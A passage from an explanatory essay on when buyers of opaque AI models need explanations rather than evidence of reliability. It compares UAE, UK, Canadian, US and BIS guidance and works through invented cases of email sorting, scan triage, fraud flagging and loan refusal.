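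If a court rejects the opaque model and uses the readable one, it gets 170 more wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants. Some of those defendants may stay in prison needlessly, and others may go free and hurt someone. Anyone who thinks sentencing exists only to prevent crime will probably accept the opaque model in both places, but anyone who agrees with Vredenburgh that legitimate punishment requires intelligible rules will not, because greater accuracy doesn't make the rules intelligible. Seth Lazar's view of political power also counts against the opaque model. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he argues that the public must be able to know how those who govern them use power, and to challenge it.

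Even in medicine, whether proven reliability can replace an explanation may depend on how much the model decides on its own. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

The lender's case is more like the court's than the hospital's. The lender wants to avoid losses and the applicant wants the loan, so their interests conflict. She can apply elsewhere, but that may not help if other lenders license the same model. She also needs to know why she was refused so that she can correct her file or improve her chances. A more accurate model would wrongly refuse fewer people, but those it still wrongly refused would not learn why.

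### What evidence of reliability would have to include

Where reliability can replace an explanation, the evidence for it has to be much stronger than a vendor's AUC. The sepsis and pneumonia cases suggest what a buyer should require:

1. **A local test by someone other than the vendor.** It should use recent cases from the buyer's own records and run silently before anyone acts on the scores.
2. **An outcome chosen in advance.** It should be the event the buyer cares about, such as sepsis confirmed by clinical criteria, not a billing code.
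3. **A comparison with what the buyer would otherwise use.** That includes the existing staff and a simple model. The test should count only predictions that arrive before staff have recognised the problem themselves.
4. **Results for separate groups.** These should include any group that has received unusual treatment in the past, as the asthmatic patients had.
5. **A trial of the decision itself.** Accurate predictions may not improve anyone's health, so the buyer needs to compare what happens to people when staff use the model and when they do not.
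6. **A list of approved uses.** London compares this to the conditions for which doctors may prescribe a drug. Any new use needs its own evidence.
7. **Continued checks.** The buyer should repeat the main tests after every update and whenever its patients or applicants change.

Showing that a model is reliable can take many test cases. If a model makes no serious errors in *n* cases, the buyer can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without a serious error. If a group makes up 2% of patients, the hospital would have to test the model on about 15,000 patients to include 300 from that group.

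A lender also has no repayment records for the people it refuses, though it could get some by approving a random sample of them. The complex model in the earlier example refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, 575 of whom would default. If the lender approved 100 of the 2,000 at random, about 29 would default. At £4,000 lost per default and £400 earned per repaid loan, the experiment would cost about £86,500. A lender that will not pay for this has good evidence about the people it approves but much less about those it refuses, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

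## How much explainability a given use requires

Good test results can't fully justify refusing a loan, so the lender also needs some explanation. How much it needs depends partly on where it operates, because official bodies differ widely on this.

### Official answers for the same credit model

Suppose the lender wants to license the model with 800 boosted trees, and the vendor will let the lender's validator inspect every tree.

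The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest requirement. Its 2022 standards, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, require a firm to understand a third-party model fully. Read literally, the standards would require the lender to turn down the 800-tree model because a validator can't grasp the trees' combined effect, even though the vendor has hidden nothing. The secret three-feature scorecard would also fail until the vendor disclosed the formula.

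The UK's ICO bases its advice on the type of data. If an organisation uses data about people's demographics, behaviour or social circumstances, the ICO advises it to prioritise interpretability and avoid black boxes, because of the risk of bias and discrimination. Missed payments are a form of behaviour, and the ICO counts ensembles as black boxes, so this purchase would go against its advice. The ICO is more open to complex models for biological or physical data, but only for scientific insight, such as predicting the structure of proteins, or for operational functions, such as steering a vehicle.

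Data type is only a rough guide to how much an explanation matters. An email-sorting tool processes text about people and may do no harm, while a model that reads only blood tests could decide who gets life insurance. The ICO partly allows for this by telling organisations to consider the effect on people as well as the data type, and by asking for less effort on interpretability where the stakes are low.

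Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), leaves more of the decision to the buyer. Under *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, the explainability a firm requires may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the possible effect on customers. For a black box, the firm should consider whether it needs "alternative controls". The firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them or if it can justify the choice. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any type of model.

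On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's concept, design, development data and performance, to have its own staff or outsiders validate the model, and to keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

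Interpretability measures play a small role in SR 26-2. The regulators mention them, along with benchmarking against other models, as checks that may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. A lender could therefore validate the boosted trees with ALE plots and a comparison with a GAM, without claiming to understand the whole model.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Whether or not it follows SR 26-2, a US lender must give rejected applicants specific reasons for the decision.

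The guidance also excludes generative AI (such as LLMs) and agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other AI, including a neural network that scores applicants. The regulators still expect a bank to use its own risk management to determine the controls on anything the guidance leaves out, so a bank that buys an LLM to assess loans would do this with less official help.

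Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, giving their own views and not BIS policy, propose the exception mentioned earlier as a compromise. It would cover a model that is significantly better than simpler ones and has only a limited shortfall in explainability. The safeguards could include frequent repeat tests, some by third parties, and "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. Where a model could seriously harm consumers or the bank, the bank should be ready to withdraw it quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest allowing complex ones only for some types of risk, or setting a stricter minimum on the results.

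They do not quantify "significantly better" or "limited", but the complex model's small lead in the earlier lending benchmark would probably not justify an exception.

| | Status | Likely answer on the 800 trees |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Central bank's standards | Unfit, unless the lender can show that it fully understands them |
| United Kingdom | Data protection regulator's good practice | Avoid them and choose a readable model |
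| Canada | Guideline, from May 2027 | Possible, with controls that suit the use |
| United States | Guidance that regulators do not enforce | Possible, if the lender validates them and can still give applicants true reasons |
| BIS paper | Proposal to regulators | Possible as an exception, if they are clearly better |

The bodies disagree partly because they guard against different harms. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank might rate a model for small emergency loans as immaterial because it is a minor part of the bank's business, even though an applicant who is refused could lose her home. OSFI makes this mistake less likely by including effects on customers among the factors in a model's risk rating.

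### Canada's scale for government decisions

Canada's federal government requires more explanation of its own automated decisions when they could do more harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers both purchased and in-house systems and sorts them into four levels, from level I, where a decision's effects are usually reversible and brief, to level IV, where they are usually irreversible and perpetual. Under the 2023 version, a department using a level I system only has to publish an explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must also explain each refusal of a benefit or service to the person concerned.

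In its draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed that this individual explanation include the main factors, such as the weights in a score, and how officers used the output. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make systems more transparent. Departments and their suppliers should check the amended version for their exact duties.

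The 2023 version also has licence terms that other buyers could copy. The department must receive and keep every released version of a proprietary system, and retain the right to test it, or have outsiders test it, for an audit, investigation or court case. With those terms, a lender could rerun an application from March on the version used at the time, even after the vendor had updated the model in June.

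Departments determine the level with a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and level III starts at just over half the points. Safeguards can lower the level. For example, a system with 90 points has 53% of the maximum, which is level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the separate points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from the 90, and the system drops to 45%, which is level II.

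Under the questionnaire's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. On questions about risk, a system can therefore look safer when the vendor discloses less about its model. Anyone who reuses the questionnaire should assume the worst answer until the vendor supplies a better one.

### Six questions for any purchase

These texts, together with the evidence on explanations and reliability, suggest six questions. A buyer should ask them in this order:

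1. How serious would a wrong output be, and could anyone undo the harm? If the harm is small and brief, a black box may be good enough.
2. Does the buyer owe the affected person reasons? If so, the buyer must be able to give her true ones, and greater accuracy does not remove that requirement.
3. How soon do errors show? An error that staff notice the same day does limited damage even if nobody can explain it. A hidden fault can affect thousands of people before anyone looks for it.
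4. Can the buyer measure outcomes for everyone the model affects? If not, it cannot establish that the model is reliable, and reading the model becomes the main way to find faults.
5. How freely can a person disagree with the model? Someone with separate evidence, enough time and the authority to overrule it can catch errors that testing missed.
6. Is there a readable alternative? If there is, the buyer should choose it unless the opaque model is better by a margin that matters to the people affected.

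The answers about harm and reasons determine how much explainability a use requires. Quick detection, measurable outcomes and human disagreement can make up for a lack of explanation, but they can't replace reasons that the buyer owes someone. The search for an alternative comes last because a buyer with a good readable model doesn't need to accept any shortfall in explainability. All numbers in the four purchases below are invented.

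### Sorting permit emails

A city can reasonably buy an LLM-based tool that sends each email about building permits to the right team, even though the model is a black box. A mistake usually delays the sender by a day or two, and the city does not owe her an explanation of why her email went to a particular team. The wrong team notices the mistake and forwards the email with one click, and the software counts these corrections. A keyword list would be readable, but it misdirects 120 of every 1,000 emails, compared with 30 for the LLM.

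The main danger is that an important email, such as a warning about unsafe scaffolding, could be put in the folder for emails that need no reply, where nobody would notice it. Staff should either read everything in that folder or have the vendor remove it.

The city also has to watch for new functions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes forwarding emails by defined keywords from the directive, but includes sorting clients' applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria. If an update starts ranking permit applications by apparent difficulty, some applicants will wait longer for reasons they can't see. The city should assess that function as if it were a new purchase.

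### Prioritising scans for a radiologist

A hospital buys a neural network that moves scans with suspected bleeding in the brain to the front of the queue. A wrong output could contribute to a death, which alone would suggest a demanding standard of explainability, but the other considerations favour the tool. The patient needs an explanation of her diagnosis, which the radiologist can give her from the scan. He reads every scan, so he usually finds a misplaced one within hours, and the hospital can check the tool's output against his findings for every patient. Because he has the image in front of him, he can also disregard the tool's output. A scorecard can't read images, so the realistic alternative is to read the scans in order of arrival.

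Suppose 100 scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and five show a bleed. If the scans are read in order of arrival, a patient with a bleed waits about four hours on average. The tool moves 20 scans to the front, including four of the five with bleeds, and those four patients wait less than 50 minutes on average. The fifth waits about five hours on average, nearly an hour longer than without the tool. The hospital should therefore cap the time any scan can wait, and check whether the missed bleeds are concentrated in one group, such as children.

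The ICO's advice does not settle this case. The ICO classes diagnostic data as biological, but sorting patients' scans is not scientific research, and it affects people more directly than most operational functions. For high-impact uses, the ICO tells organisations to weigh safety and performance heavily, which supports a careful local trial. If the tool also used patients' postcodes or insurance status, the hospital would have to address the ICO's concerns about bias.

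If the hospital let the tool clear scans that nobody then read, it would need much stronger evidence, from a trial of that exact use. The radiologist would have no chance to disagree with the tool, and missed bleeds would stay hidden until patients got worse.

### Flagging benefit fraud

A welfare agency buys a model that scores benefit recipients and refers the most suspicious cases to investigators. If the agency suspends payments by mistake, a family may be evicted, and paying the money later won't get their home back. The agency owes reasons to anyone whose benefits it stops. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies even before payments stop. Under the government's guide, launching an investigation into someone's conduct is an administrative decision, and software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction is within the directive's scope.

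Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, and the model flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It flags 5,750 people, of whom 4,950, or 86%, have done nothing wrong. The agency may need months to clear them. It will find few of the 200 cases of fraud that the model missed, because investigating 500 unflagged claimants at random would be expected to uncover only one. The agency therefore can't measure the model's reliability well enough to rely on that measurement instead of an explanation.

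Investigators can collect their own evidence, but they start with a suspicion and may read innocent irregularities as confirmation. Readable rules are a better alternative. For example, a rule could compare the income a claimant declared with her employer's payroll records. The investigator then has a fact to check for each flag. Claimants' files are social data, for which the ICO also recommends this kind of model.

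A readable model can still be wrong. The Australian benefits algorithm described earlier used simple arithmetic, but it rested on a false assumption about people's earnings. The agency has to check that each rule is a fair sign of fraud. It may withhold exact thresholds from the public so that fraudsters can't work around them, but it should disclose them to an independent auditor.

### Refusing loans

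Being refused a loan is serious, although the applicant may be able to borrow elsewhere. The law in both the EU and the United States requires the lender to give her reasons. Defaults take months or years to appear, and the lender never finds out which refusals were wrong. The loan officer usually has little information that the model lacks. A GAM is often a realistic alternative, so the lender should normally require at least a medium grade.

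The lender could make an exception for the 800 trees, which have a low grade, on conditions like those Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose. The trees would have to outperform the GAM on the lender's own borrowers by a margin the lender set in advance. The validator would have to be able to inspect them, and the reasons the lender gives applicants for the trees' decisions would have to pass the fidelity tests. A model whose workings the vendor keeps secret would not qualify, because the shortfall in explainability would not be limited.

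The lender also needs another model to switch to if the circuit breaker trips. OSFI recommends that firms keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback, and the lender could do the same with the scorecard it built for the comparison. It might switch to the scorecard automatically if the weekly refusal rate moved outside a range it had set.

A lender can also avoid using the tree-based model to decide applications. The ICO found that some banks and insurers use an opaque "challenger" model to select features for a readable model or to check its performance, while the readable model makes the decisions. If loan officers see the challenger's scores, however, the ICO expects the lender to hold the challenger to the same explainability standards as the main model.

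| Purchase | Minimum grade | Explanations required | Safeguards | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting permit emails | Black box | A list of the categories and a log of where each email went | One-click correction, a weekly count of errors, and deadlines that run from the first receipt | The tool deletes or answers emails, or ranks applicants |
| Prioritising scans | Black box | Approved uses, origin of the training data, and results by patient group and scanner; heat maps are optional | A silent local trial, a cap on waiting times, and a return to order of arrival if accuracy falls | The vendor refuses a local trial, or the tool removes scans from the queue |
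| Flagging benefit fraud | Medium for the whole model, high for each flag | For investigators, the exact facts behind a flag; for claimants, the evidence against them | Payments continue until an official finds evidence and the claimant has had a chance to reply; the agency compares false flags between groups | Auditors cannot see the formula, the vendor can't explain a feature, or it earns a fee for each flag |
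| Refusing loans | Medium; low by exception | For applicants, the main reasons and realistic changes; for the validator, a plot for each feature | Tests of every new version, a fallback model, and human review of complaints | The vendor supplies only a score, the reasons fail the fidelity test, or the gain in accuracy could be chance |

### Whether a human's final decision lowers the requirement

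A lower grade is enough for the radiologist's tool because it only advises, and the radiologist examines every scan and can judge it without the tool. The case for a lower grade is much weaker when a loan officer makes the final decision but sees only the score and the same features the model used. An explanation may just make her more inclined to accept the score.

Sometimes the human reviewer never sees the cases a tool rejects. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a recruitment tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and gives the hiring manager a shortlist. If the shortlist has 20 names, the manager decides only about those 20 people, and the tool has already rejected the other 480. The firm reports that the ICO found employers often believe they are using "decision support" when the tool is in practice deciding alone. Another law firm, Burges Salmon, cites an established body of research finding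 that human reviewers frequently "rubber stamp" an algorithm's output.

UK law treats a decision as fully automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. Rules in force since 5 February 2026 let organisations make such decisions more easily but require them to provide safeguards, as *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains (Erskine-Fox). The ICO was still consulting on its updated guidance about these rules in spring 2026, and the guidance was still a draft when the ICO published an impact assessment in May (ICO, 2026).

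The Dutch data protection authority said in July 2025 that for human involvement to be meaningful, assessors must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, advises that human oversight depends heavily on its design, and that riskier uses need more formal and robust processes (EDPS (2026)).

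Canada's federal government does not accept human involvement as a substitute for explanation. Its directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the system only provides a score or a summary. At the higher impact levels, a department must provide both a human decision and an individual explanation. This seems right, because applicants who are refused need to know why, regardless of who made the decision. Involving an officer can even raise the requirement, since she needs an explanation that helps her judge the score, in addition to the applicant's.

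A lender can check whether its officers' judgement makes a difference by asking them to record a decision on a random sample of applications before they see the model's score, and another afterwards. Suppose the model would refuse 100 of these applicants, and the officers approve 30 of them before seeing the scores but only two of those 30 afterwards. The model may have been right about many of the other 28, so the lender should ask the officers why they changed their minds. If they can point only to the score, the lender should require the same grade and explanations as for a fully automated system.
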